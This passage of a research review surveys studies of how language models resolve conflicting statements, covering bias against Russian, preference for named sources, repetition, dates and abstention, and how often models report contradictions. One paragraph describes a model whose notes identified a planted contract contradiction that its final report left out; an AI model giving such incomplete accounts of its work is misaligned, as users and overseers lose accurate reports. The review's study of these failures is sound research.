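To estimate the bias between two languages across all the models, Östling and Kurfalı fitted a hierarchical statistical model. It assumes that each combination of a language model (m) and a question language (q) has its own bias, and that these biases vary around a common average, b:

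b(m, q) ~ Normal(b, σ)

P(first language wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(m, q)))

The probability applies only to trials that one of the languages won. A bias of zero means each language wins half of those trials. The spread, σ, describes how much the combinations differ. Estimating everything together lets combinations with many wins inform the estimates for those with few.

The bias is in log-odds, so exponentiating it gives odds. For Chinese against Russian at 25,000 words, the average bias has a 95% interval from 2.54 to 4.17. In his talk, Kurfalı converted this interval to estimated odds between about 13 to 1 and 65 to 1 in favor of Chinese. The next table converts other intervals in the same way. Values above 1 favor the language named first.

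| Languages | Odds at 1,000 words | Odds at 25,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese over Russian | 13–52 | 13–65 |
| English over Russian | 15–64 | 7.5–38 |
| German over Russian | 11–45 | 5.7–29 |
| Turkish over Russian | 10–41 | 11–62 |
| Chinese over German | 0.8–2.9 | 1.1–4.6 |
| Chinese over English | 0.5–1.8 | 1.0–3.6 |
| Chinese over Turkish | 0.9–3.2 | 0.8–3.2 |
| English over German | 2.5–10 | 0.5–1.9 |
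| English over Turkish | 2.0–7.2 | 0.4–1.6 |

The bias against Russian is clear at all five lengths. The advantage of Chinese at 25,000 words is far less certain. The interval for Chinese against English just includes even odds (its lower end is 0.96), and even odds are well inside the interval for Chinese against Turkish. At 1,000 words, English clearly beats German and Turkish and is about level with Chinese, so the general preference for Chinese does not hold for short texts.

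Across all 12 models, Chinese beat Russian 567 times and lost 98 times, which is about 6 to one. The estimated odds of 13 to 65 are higher because they describe the bias of a typical combination of model and question language. In many combinations Russian almost never won, and most of its wins came from a few others, mainly those with Russian questions. Adding up the counts gives these few combinations a large influence on the ratio.

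Both figures also leave out the trials that neither language won. With GPT-5-mini, English beat Russian in 93 trials and lost in 4, which gives odds of about 23 to one. In nearly all of the other 23 trials, the model gave the same surname both times, so each language supplied one of the two answers. English therefore supplied about 209 of the 240 answers, or 87%. A user of this model would still get the Russian version about one time in eight.

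### Models from China and the West

Östling and Kurfalı then fitted separate averages for the three models from China and the nine from North America and France. Both groups disfavored Russian and tended to favor Chinese, but the Chinese models did so more strongly. At 25,000 words, the estimated log-odds for Chinese over Russian were 5.5 for the Chinese models and 2.9 for the Western models.

For the Chinese models, the estimated log-odds for Turkish over Russian are about 80, an absurdly large value that would mean odds of more than 10³⁴ to one. The estimate is so large because Russian never beat Turkish in these models at that length. Turkish won 51 times in Qwen3-4B and 18 times in GLM-4-9B, and neither language won in Yi-1.5-9B. When one side has no wins, a larger bias always fits the data at least slightly better, so the counts set no upper limit on the estimate.

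When one language wins every trial, only the prior, the range of values that the researchers considered plausible beforehand, limits how high the estimate can go. Their prior was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, which limits it very little. The positive half of that distribution has a median of 67, so an estimate near 80 mostly reflects the prior. If the trials are treated as independent, 69 wins in a row are good evidence that the odds are above roughly 22 to one, but they can't show how far above. At 1,000 words, Russian won 8 times and lost 225, which puts the odds against it at about 28 to one.

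The stronger bias against Russian in the Chinese models may have little to do with China. All three had weak Russian controls at 25,000 words. The difference persists at 1,000 words, where Russian won 7% of its decided trials in the Chinese models and 15% in the Western ones. But the Chinese models are also small, and some small Western models were at least as biased at that length, with Russian winning 7% in Gemma-3-4B and 3% in Mistral-Nemo.

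Östling and Kurfalı also report a weak bias against English that appears only in the Chinese models. Excluding trials with Russian, English won 83 trials and lost 197 in the three Chinese models at 25,000 words. At 1,000 words it won 145 and lost 149, so the bias is absent from short texts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also shows the bias. English won 15 of its non-Russian trials at 25,000 words and lost 91, a worse record than in any of the Chinese models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini favor English so strongly that the Western average does not show this. With only three Chinese models and such varied Western ones, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of where a model was made.

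### Spelling and shared sentences

Nobody knows why Russian does so badly. Östling and Kurfalı doubt that the amount of training data explains it, since Turkish often beats English. They also rejected Russian's Cyrillic script as an explanation, because Chinese has its own script and usually wins.

The second argument depends on how the paper spells the surnames. In its Chinese example, "Delcroft" and "Ashwren" stay in Latin letters. The paper gives no Russian example and does not say which alphabet it used for the names in Russian. Russian newspapers normally write foreign names in Cyrillic. If the Russian statements did the same, Russian may have been the only language in which the answer itself was in a different script, and the success of Chinese would not rule out script as the cause.

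Zhao and colleagues found that documents in Chinese, Japanese and Bengali were less effective at correcting a model's mistakes about named entities than at correcting its reasoning. They attribute this to the distance between scripts. Russian was not among the ten languages they tested.

Spelling could also distort the scoring. If a program searched the answers for "Delcroft" and a model wrote the name in Cyrillic, the trial would count as a retrieval failure instead of a win for Russian. Zhao and colleagues measured how many correct answers exact matching misses by comparing it with a judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, that allowed for variant spellings. On questions that models answered from memory, their measured accuracy was higher with the judge by an average of 3.5 percentage points in English, 5.3 in Chinese and 8.1 in Icelandic.

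A similar problem cannot explain the bias in the strongest models. GPT-5-mini gave at least one recognizable surname in each of its 2,400 answers about bilingual conflicts, both at 1,000 words and at 25,000, so the scoring lost none of its Russian answers. In models with hundreds of retrieval failures, though, some could be correct answers in unexpected spellings.

A broader weakness is that the binomial test assumes independent trials, and these are not independent. The 120 trials comparing two languages reuse the same eight sentences in the same eight articles. Each of the four question categories supplies 30 trials, one for each combination of six surname arrangements and five question languages. An awkward Russian sentence, or a bad translation of the article around it, could affect all 30 trials in its category. If the trials within a category always agreed, there would be only four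 independent results, and all four would favor the same language by chance 12.5% of the time.

The largest differences are less fragile. English's 93 wins over Russian in GPT-5-mini must come from all four categories, because any three contain only 90 trials. They must also come from at least 19 of the 24 contrastive pairs. Smaller differences that only just pass the test are less reliable.

Agreement among the 12 models does not solve the problem, because they all read the same sentences. A flaw in the Russian text could bias all of them against it, and the hierarchical model has no term for the sentence or the article. The influence of the question language is better supported, since Ki and colleagues found it with about 12,000 question-answer pairs from many Wikipedia articles. A convincing test of the bias against Russian would need many more sentences, preferably in articles that Russian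 journalists wrote.

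## Naming a source for each statement

An experimenter can change a statement's named source by adding one line above each version of a record and leaving the rest of the text alone. This is easier than changing the statement's language, which changes every word, so a bad translation can look like a bias against the language. Schuster and colleagues added such lines to their pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and products to test which source's version a model gives when two sources disagree.

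They invented the sources too, because a model may associate a real newspaper with certain politics or readers. There were four types:

- government agencies, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights
- newspapers, with names based on common American ones ("The Herald" plus an invented place)
- people with common American first and last names, leaving out any combination that has a page in the English Wikipedia
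- social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505

In a preliminary check, each of the 13 models assigned at least 98% of the invented names to the right type.

### How the score works

The model answers the same multiple-choice question twice, first with two unattributed tables and then with a source above each table. The score is the change in the probability of an answer:

SP = P(A | sources) − P(A | no sources)

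SP stands for source preference, and A is the answer in the table whose source is being tested. Take the earlier example of Sarah Kim's year of birth, and suppose that the Civil Registry gives 1986 and a social media user gives 1987. With invented numbers for the effect of the sources, the calculation looks like this:

| Place of the 1986 table | Share for 1986, no sources | Share for 1986, with sources | Change |
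|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.675 | +0.125 |

The score is 12.5 percentage points in favor of the government source. With sources named, 1986 has an average share of 67.5%, which is 17.5 points above an even split, but the model already favored 1986 by 5 points when no source was named. The subtraction keeps those 5 points from being credited to the Civil Registry. It also removes the model's preference for whichever table comes second. Schuster and colleagues averaged the score over all 7,440 conflict pairs in both orders.

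The subtraction doesn't remove the limits of the scale. A source can raise a share of 0.35 by up to 65 points but a share of 0.97 by only 3. Models with a strong preference for one position therefore have less room to show a preference for a source, and they tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.4). Schuster and colleagues conclude that their estimates are conservative. The average also doesn't show how the effect is spread across pairs. A score of 10 points could come from a slight change in every pair or a complete reversal in a tenth of them.

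These contexts are very short. Each table has about a dozen rows, with the source directly above it. In a haystack of news articles, the name of the newspaper might appear only once, hundreds of words before the statement, and the model would have to connect the two. Schuster and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear whether their results apply to long documents.

### Which sources win

All 13 models favored a version with a source, whatever its type, over a version labeled "No source available". Part of this effect may come from the label, which reads like a warning. When the researchers deleted the label and stopped mentioning sources in the instructions, almost all the models still favored versions attributed to government agencies and newspapers, though less strongly. Under these conditions, naming a person or a social media user had mixed effects.

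When both versions had a source, the combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last, with no clear order between those two. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Each model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that favored government over newspapers and newspapers over people also favored government over people.

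The ranking doesn't show the size of the differences, which can be small. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, a government source gained 29.6 points against a table with no source but only 3.4 against a social media user.

All the models tended to favor more popular sources, preferring newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with at most 5,000, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check whether the models were just favoring larger numbers, the researchers relabeled the circulation figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared.

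Personal characteristics had only weak effects. Most models slightly favored people with academic titles, women, and older people. In the studies of human readers that Schuster and colleagues cite, by contrast, men had more credibility than women. The paper is inconsistent about age. According to its main text, two models favored young people over old ones, but according to an appendix, young people were the least credible group for every model.

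### Asking a model which source is credible

A simpler method is to leave out the tables and ask the model which source is more credible, the Melvidra News Press or Matthew Chen. Schuster and colleagues tried this for 15 contrasts between sources in each of the 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139, the model favored the same side as it had with the tables, but more strongly. In 38, it reversed a significant preference. For example, Llama-3.1-70B gave the younger person's version of a fact more often than the older person's, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

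A direct question would therefore have predicted the wrong direction in about one case in five. The larger effects in the 139 cases are less informative, because a prompt that contains only two names gives the model little else to respond to, and because the researchers measured these answers against an even split instead of subtracting a baseline. The models also agreed with one another more when asked directly, perhaps because their answers reflect common opinions about credibility that do not always determine how they use a source.

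Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found a similar gap with real sources. They asked 12 models to compare news outlets directly and to choose between two articles with the same content but attributed to different outlets. The agreement between the two resulting rankings varied widely by model and kind of source. GPT-4.1-Mini tended to favor outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but outlets with more followers when choosing between articles.

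### More sources or more copies

If two people report the same fact independently, that is better evidence than one report. Two copies of one person's report are no better than one. Most experiments on repetition cannot separate these cases, because each new copy could pass for a new witness. Schuster and colleagues separated them by setting one government table against social media users, the most and least favored types in their ranking, in three ways:

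| Test | Social media tables | Users named | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One table naming two users | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |
| The same table twice from one user | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |

The last column shows how much the score changed from its value with one table from one user. Naming a second user above the same table changed the score by 6.17 points, while printing the table again under the same user's name changed it by 30.04. Attributing the second copy to a different user added another 3.86 points. Most of the apparent effect of a majority therefore comes from repeating the text.

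When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models reversed their ranking and favored it over the government's table, even when both copies came from the same user. When the social media table appeared once but named two users, the models still favored the government's table.

The comparison is slightly uneven because a second user adds one name to a heading, while a second table adds a dozen rows. Ten named users might have a larger effect, as might two users who each described Sarah Kim in their own words. The shifts are also absolute differences, so the 6.17 could include some models that moved toward the government.

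Models usually chose a repeated table with no source over a single table that had one. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither version had a source, so the sources still had some influence. In the long Xaltruvia texts, repeating a statement without naming a source also made models much more likely to choose it.

Models may discount copies more when the copies are reworded and the context also includes a document from the other side. Naphade gave models one document on each side of a contested question, then added more documents to one side. Paraphrases of a single document quickly lost their effect, while different documents kept more of theirs.

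Some newer models are much better at recognizing that several pages rest on one source. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave 12 models sets of five pages about invented claims, such as that Veramoor was founded in 1204. The pages in each set agreed, but their citations all led back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96% of the 100 cases and GPT-4o in 72%. OpenAI's o3 did so in 5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in none. These last five models accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that had independent primary records, so they were not just cautious about every claim.

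Two of the five models, Haiku and Sonnet, did well because of how the weak page was worded. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed the common origin, these two treated most of the claims as established. GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus still distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones. An explicit map of the citations helped GPT-4o-mini only a little, and it still overstated 22 of 30 claims. It overstated none when the prompt stated that the pages shared a weak origin. Because these pages do not contradict one another, the test measures how firmly a model asserts a claim, not which of two claims it chooses.

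### Reducing the effect of repetition

The easiest remedy is an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility before deciding, and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition in all four model families, but only Llama-3.1-70B went back to ranking the sources as it had without repetition.

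They then trained Gemma-3-4B to answer as if nothing had been repeated. They kept an unchanged copy of the model, the teacher, and trained a second copy, the student, to imitate it. Each training example consisted of two prompts with the same conflict, U with each table once and R with one table repeated. The training minimized the following loss, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Kurfalı and Östling used to compare models:

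L = λ · D(teacher(U) ‖ student(U)) + (1 − λ) · D(teacher(U) ‖ student(R))

Here teacher(U) means the probabilities that the teacher gives the two answers after reading U. The first term penalizes the student for departing from the teacher when nothing is repeated, which protects the original preferences between sources. The second penalizes the student if its answer to the repeated version differs from the teacher's answer to the unrepeated one. With λ = 0.2, the second term has four times the weight of the first. (An appendix gives λ as 200, presumably by mistake, since the second weight would then be negative.)

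Suppose the teacher gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 when each table appears once. Before training, the student gives the same probabilities for U, so the first term is zero. If repeating the second table changes the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence in the second term is 0.38, and the loss is 0.8 × 0.38, or about 0.31. Training lowers the loss by moving the student's probabilities for R back toward 0.6 and 0.4.

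The training data came from 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and people as sources. The test used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users, so the student had seen neither the facts nor the types of source. The results, averaged over seven training runs, combine the training with the instruction to assess credibility:

| Gemma-3-4B | Original | Trained and instructed |
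|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repetition in that conflict | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repetition in that conflict | 33.2 | 7.2 |

When a statement attributed to a government conflicted with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, while 72.5% of the original preference for the government statement remained. In the original model, repetition has a larger effect than the preference for government in both conflicts, so a second copy of the opposing statement can overturn that preference. After the change, the effect of repetition is smaller than the preference in both conflicts.

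It is unclear how much of this is due to the training alone, since the final figures include the instruction. The method also needs testing beyond one small model and exact copies of tables. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that a program could simply delete exact duplicates. That would be harder with real documents, and sometimes wrong, because two independent sources may report the same fact in similar words. The same problem applies to the trained model, which responded more similarly to two users in one table and two users in two tables. This is desirable only if the second table contains no new evidence.

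### Real outlets, journals and shops

Khan and colleagues studied the sources that an agent, a model that searches and selects on a user's behalf, would meet in practice. Their larger models had strong and similar preferences, while the smallest had weak ones. Many of the preferences depended sensibly on the subject. In comparisons between research papers that included one from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the models chose that paper 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision.

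Other preferences depended on how a source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by its full name, but only 53% when it was identified by its handle on X, @apfactcheck. A model may therefore fail to recognize a reputable source when its name is written in an unfamiliar way, and Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could gain credibility by using the familiar form of a reputable source's name.

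They also used real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article per event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers switched the outlets' names between the articles, the choices shifted with the names, so right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favor any outlet barely reduced the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

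In these experiments, models judge which article is better, not which of two facts is true, and an outlet's reputation is reasonable to consider when judging quality. A source preference is harder to defend when it makes an agent pass over a better product. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 agents search the web for products, hotels and research papers. A language model that could not see the sources judged which of the user's requirements each result met. When results met the same requirements and held the same place in the list, ten of the 12 agents favored Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

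Song and colleagues then compared results where only one met an extra requirement. In cases where the agent picked just one result, it picked the worse one 68% of the time (the median) when that result came from a favored site and the better one came from a disfavored site. In the reverse case, it picked the worse one 2% of the time. The websites' names may not explain all of this gap, because the researchers classified sites by how often agents chose their results, and some unmeasured advantage of those results could contribute.

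Their test with switched labels is more conclusive. It kept titles and descriptions fixed and changed the site address shown with a result. Showing a favored site's address instead of a disfavored one's made every agent more likely to choose the result in every domain, by 2.5 to 64.7 points. For the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase was 14 to 27 points.

Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with an invented shop. When one shop's label was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of comparisons between equally good products. When the label was on the better product half the time, they chose that shop about half the time. Balanced training also nearly removed an existing preference for Amazon. A model can evidently learn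 to rely on the source instead of checking the product, though commercial models may have acquired their preferences in some other way.

### Dates and authors

A date can influence an answer much as a source can. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages and asked models which passage was more relevant to a query. The dates alone reversed more than 25% of Llama-3-8B's preferences.

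A text's publication date bears on whether it is current, but the date on which someone downloaded it should not matter. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) varied the download date in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*. In one example, a Wikipedia page from August 2024 lists the hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a version from July 2025 lists him with the Boston Bruins. The researchers ask the model for his team on July 16, 2025. They tell it when each version was written and label one version as downloaded on July 16 and the other on July 17, then switch the two download dates.

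Across 595 pages, five open models gave the up-to-date answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often when the older version of a page had the download date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. With invented facts, the drop exceeded 90 points. Telling the models not to choose by download date made little difference. But the effect was small when both download dates were months after the date in the question, so the models were not simply favoring whichever page had the earlier date.

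On a separate set of 128 Wikipedia pages, the same switch changed the results of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points. Reasoning may partly explain the small change, since letting Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering reduced its drop from 30.1 points to 11.1. Both newer models always reason, so Oh and colleagues could not test them without reasoning.

Some models respond more to dates than to warnings about quality. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a written summary and a series of measurements that supported opposite predictions. The models usually followed the more recent evidence when the two covered different periods. They were worse at discounting evidence that was marked as corrupted or had half its values missing. The comparison depends on how clear each signal was, and a timestamp may be easier to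 use than a series with missing values.

The source of a statement also affects whether a model accepts it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a human and another language model had given opposite answers. They compared each reply with the model's answer to the question alone, a baseline similar to the one Schuster and colleagues used. When the human was described as an expert, 81% to 95% of the changed answers moved toward the human's, depending on the set of questions, compared with 28% to 40% when the human was described as a friend. However, the models kept most of their original answers, changing only 7% to 13% even when the human was an expert.

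For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, Bajaj and Tiganj measured the change in log-odds as well as in percentage points. Log-odds partly avoid the scale limits of Schuster and colleagues' score. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.98 is 3 points and a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is 10, but the first is the larger change in log-odds (0.95 compared with 0.41). When nine sources gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the log-odds moved toward it by 7.97 if the sources were experts, 3.70 if they were other language models and 2.31 if they were friends.

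An author's nationality can affect how a model rates a statement, even when nothing contradicts the statement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another when no author was named. Attributing the same statements to Chinese people lowered all four models' ratings, most of all those of the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner.

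## Whether models report the conflict

The biases described so far would do less harm if the answer also mentioned the conflicting statement, because the user could then check which one to trust. How often models do this depends heavily on what the prompt asks for. Published rates range from zero to more than three quarters, mostly because the tasks differ.

### Answers to ordinary questions

The prompt in the Xaltruvia experiment left models free to point out the contradiction. On average across ten models, 82.6% of the written answers gave one name, 14.2% gave several, and 3.1% were refusals. Kurfalı and Östling report large differences between models:

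| Model | One name | Several names | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.6% | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 14.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9% | 22.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27b | 92.5% | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.0% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
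| Gemma-2-9b | 98.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, models "almost always fail to signal uncertainty". That fits Gemma-2-9b, but Llama-3.3-70B gave several names in three out of ten answers. The last two columns probably overstate how often a user would learn of the conflict, because an answer can list two capitals without mentioning the contradiction, and a model may answer that the information is unavailable because it missed all three statements. Larger models gave a single name less often in the Qwen and Gemma families, but the Llama models show no such trend.

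OpenAI's larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, behaved differently. In a trial with the first 50 haystacks, they consistently identified the contradiction and typically refused to choose one answer. Kurfalı and Östling give no counts for this trial, and say they didn't test the two models further because the behavior was consistent and their budget was limited. Fifty haystacks are less than 3% of the full set, and if the researchers generated them in a fixed order, the first 50 may share a question or a layout. Still, the trial suggests that in 2025 it was mainly small and medium-sized models that failed to report the contradiction.

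### "Answer with only the full name"

The news experiment of 2026 seemed to show the opposite. GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4o, gave both surnames in none of its 2,400 answers about bilingual haystacks of 1,000 words, and in 13 of 2,400 at 25,000 words. Across all 12 models, 85 of 28,800 answers contained both names at 1,000 words, and 27 did at 25,000 words. Putting both statements in the same language made little difference. The highest rate was then 21 of 600, from Gemma-3-27B at 1,000 words.

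However, the question in this experiment ended with the instruction "Answer with only the full name", followed by a description of the person. Östling and Kurfalı included the instruction to imitate a typical information retrieval task, in which the user wants only the name. They also repeated a few tests without it. The table below compares how many answers gave both names, out of 3,000 in each case. These apparently consist of 2,400 answers about bilingual haystacks and 600 about haystacks in one language, so the middle column adds up the same two groups from the main experiment.

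| Model and text length | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 |
| GPT-5-nano, 1,000 words | 1 | 367 |
| GPT-5-nano, 25,000 words | 0 | 12 |

Östling and Kurfalı conclude that the pattern stays the same because most of the conflicts still go unreported, and GPT-5.2 did give a single name in 63% of its answers. But removing one sentence of the instructions raised the share of answers giving both names from almost zero to 37%, so the near-zero rate in the main experiment mostly reflects the instruction. The paper's statement that even the best models "consistently fail to detect conflicting information" is too strong for GPT-5.2, which often gave both names when it was free to do so.

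Length also had a large effect. GPT-5-nano's rate fell from 12.2% at 1,000 words to 0.4% at 25,000. It still gave at least one of the names in all but 16 of the 3,000 longer cases, so it could nearly always find one of the two statements but seldom connected them. Östling and Kurfalı report no test of GPT-5.2 on long texts without the sentence, which would tell us most about how a strong model handles a large collection of documents.

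### Blindness or obedience

When a model gives one name under such an instruction, it may have missed the conflict, or it may have noticed both names and followed the requested format. The term "conflict blindness" covers both cases because it describes only what the user sees. GPT-5.2 failed to report conflicts at least partly because it was following the instruction. The instruction made a difference in more than 1,100 cases, and in those the model was evidently able to give both names.

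The other 1,887 answers are harder to explain. The text was short and nothing restricted the reply, so GPT-5.2 could probably have found both statements. It may not have compared them, or it may have stopped at the first adequate answer. It might also have assumed that one editor or chairman succeeded the other, but we can't test this with the published counts because they combine those questions with the one about a band's original singer.

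The obvious test is to ask the model afterwards whether the articles agree. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports a similar test with conflicting instructions instead of conflicting facts. Models received two incompatible personas and either carried out a task or answered a direct question about whether the personas were compatible. When asked directly, they called the personas incompatible in 33% of replies and mentioned some tension in another 63%. During ordinary tasks, they called them incompatible in 7% of replies, mentioned some tension in 43%, and mentioned neither in the remaining half. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which acknowledged the conflict in nearly every direct check but rarely during the task.

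These figures suggest that the models can recognize the conflict when asked about it. But a question about compatibility also points the model to the problem and may lead it to find some tension, so the 96% total does not show that the models had detected the conflict during the task. The personas are also easier to notice than two conflicting surnames thousands of words apart.

AI agents seem to mention conflicting instructions even less often. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), when open models followed one of two conflicting instructions, they mentioned the conflict or hedged in 0.14% to 2.92% of replies. This range excludes replies in which the agent followed neither instruction, sometimes asking the user a question instead.

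Occasionally a model's working notes show whether it missed a contradiction or noticed it and didn't report it. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes runs in which models reviewed a contract with contradictions planted across its sections. It quotes one model's notes, which correctly explained how several clauses, read together, all favored the same party, but the final report left out the planted contradiction. A score based on the report alone would have treated this run like one in which the model never noticed the problem.

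When a user is filling a spreadsheet with editors' names, it is useful for the model to follow the format and return only a name, since an explanation would break the spreadsheet. But the user then gets a name that half the evidence contradicts, without being told. A prompt can avoid this by asking for the name and a separate note on any disagreement.

### An option to abstain

Multiple-choice tests can let the model avoid choosing either statement while still answering in the required format. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their questions about two conflicting tables. The next table shows the average probability that each model assigned to this option when the conflicting tables had no sources.

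| Family | Smallest to largest model | Probability of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 0.2%, 1.0%, 0.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 1.3%, 9.1%, 20.0% |
| Llama-3 | 3B, 8B, 70B | 2.9%, 1.5%, 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 2.0%, 46.2%, 59.4%, 29.8% |

When two conflicting tables are equally plausible, "Can't be answered" is the best of the three options. Only Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability above 50%, and eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10%. The contexts are very short, so the low figures cannot be explained by difficulty finding a statement in a long text. Larger models may do better in some families, but the largest OLMo model abstained no more than the smallest.

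Naming a source for each table raised the probability of abstaining in eight models, by almost 10 points in Qwen2.5-14B, even though it gives the model some reason to choose. The probability fell in Qwen2.5-32B (45.8%) and Gemma-3-27B (9.5%). The models still preferred some sources to others when they could abstain, and 11 of the 13 ranked the types of source as before.

Abstaining is also a poor substitute for reporting the conflict. A user who reads "Can't be answered" doesn't learn that two documents gave conflicting answers, and might conclude that neither mentioned the subject.

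### Models told to look for contradictions

Models report contradictions far more often when finding them is the whole task. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIND, the main benchmark for long documents, which uses economic reports, company filings, bond documents and nonfiction books. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 500 documents, and 375 of these form the test set. Each example took an average of two hours to create, annotate and review. The text of one report gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163, while the table beside it gives $38,813,163. In another example, a school district's total enrollment doesn't match the sum of the rows above it. The median document has 35,000 tokens, about as many as the longest English haystacks in the news experiment.

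The model has to list every inconsistency it can find, quoting the conflicting passages and explaining the problem. A second model, GPT-4.1, compares each item on the list with the inconsistency the expert inserted. The document scores 1 if any item matches and 0 if none does. The average of these scores is the recall, the share of the inserted inconsistencies that the model found. False alarms don't lower recall, which favors models that produce long lists. Still, GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies with 3.2 suggestions per document, while Gemma-3-27b found 23% with 4.7.

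Kensho, the company behind FIND, later tested newer models. The scores below are percentages from Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026).

| Model | Labor statistics | Presale reports | Company filings | Bond disclosures | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 83 | 84 | 60 | 63 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85 | 72 | 69 | 49 | 61 | 67 |
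| GPT-5 | 87 | 67 | 73 | 43 | 52 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 71 | 61 | 40 | 45 | 61 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80 | 53 | 47 | 37 | 39 | 51 |

GPT-5.5 missed about a quarter of the inserted inconsistencies, compared with more than a third for GPT-5. For both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall fell by 2.6 points with every additional 10,000 tokens in document length.

Many of the other items on GPT-5's lists were real errors that the documents' authors had missed. Experts checked its suggestions for a sample of the financial documents and books, and judged slightly more than half to be genuine. In 50 research papers, 136 of its 196 suggestions were judged genuine. These judgments were difficult, and the financial experts at first agreed on only 59% of the items.

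Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Lovering and colleagues also collected 45 financial reports with errors that analysts had found, most of them in long tables. The best models found only 7% to 11% of these. GPT-5 did better on research papers whose authors had later corrected an inconsistency, finding it in 12 of 25.

The effect of the task is especially clear for GPT-5-mini, which was tested in both FIND and the news experiment. It found 51% of the inserted inconsistencies in FIND. In news texts of 25,000 words, it gave both names in only 24 of 3,000 answers, or 0.8%. FIND instructed the model to look for inconsistencies and left it room to describe them, and GPT-5-mini produced about 5,900 tokens per document. The news prompt did neither, and the researchers had set the model to its lowest level of reasoning. The materials also differed, so we can't tell how much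 each difference contributed.

The first version of the FIND paper wrongly states that models "frequently detect the conflict" in the Xaltruvia experiment. Kurfalı and Östling found the reverse in every model they tested in full. The mistake may come from their short trial with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. One paragraph earlier, the FIND paper correctly cites the same experiment as evidence that models detect conflicts poorly, so it contains the kind of inconsistency it studies. Its authors had used models to check late drafts and had fixed five other inconsistencies.

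*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* describes a method that asks a model repeatedly for contradictory sentences. After each answer, the method deletes the sentences the model flagged and gives it the remaining text, stopping when the model finds nothing more. A final request then removes doubtful items from the list of flagged sentences. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, this located more of the contradictory sentences than asking once, but it was not clearly better at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction.

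### More reasoning and newer models

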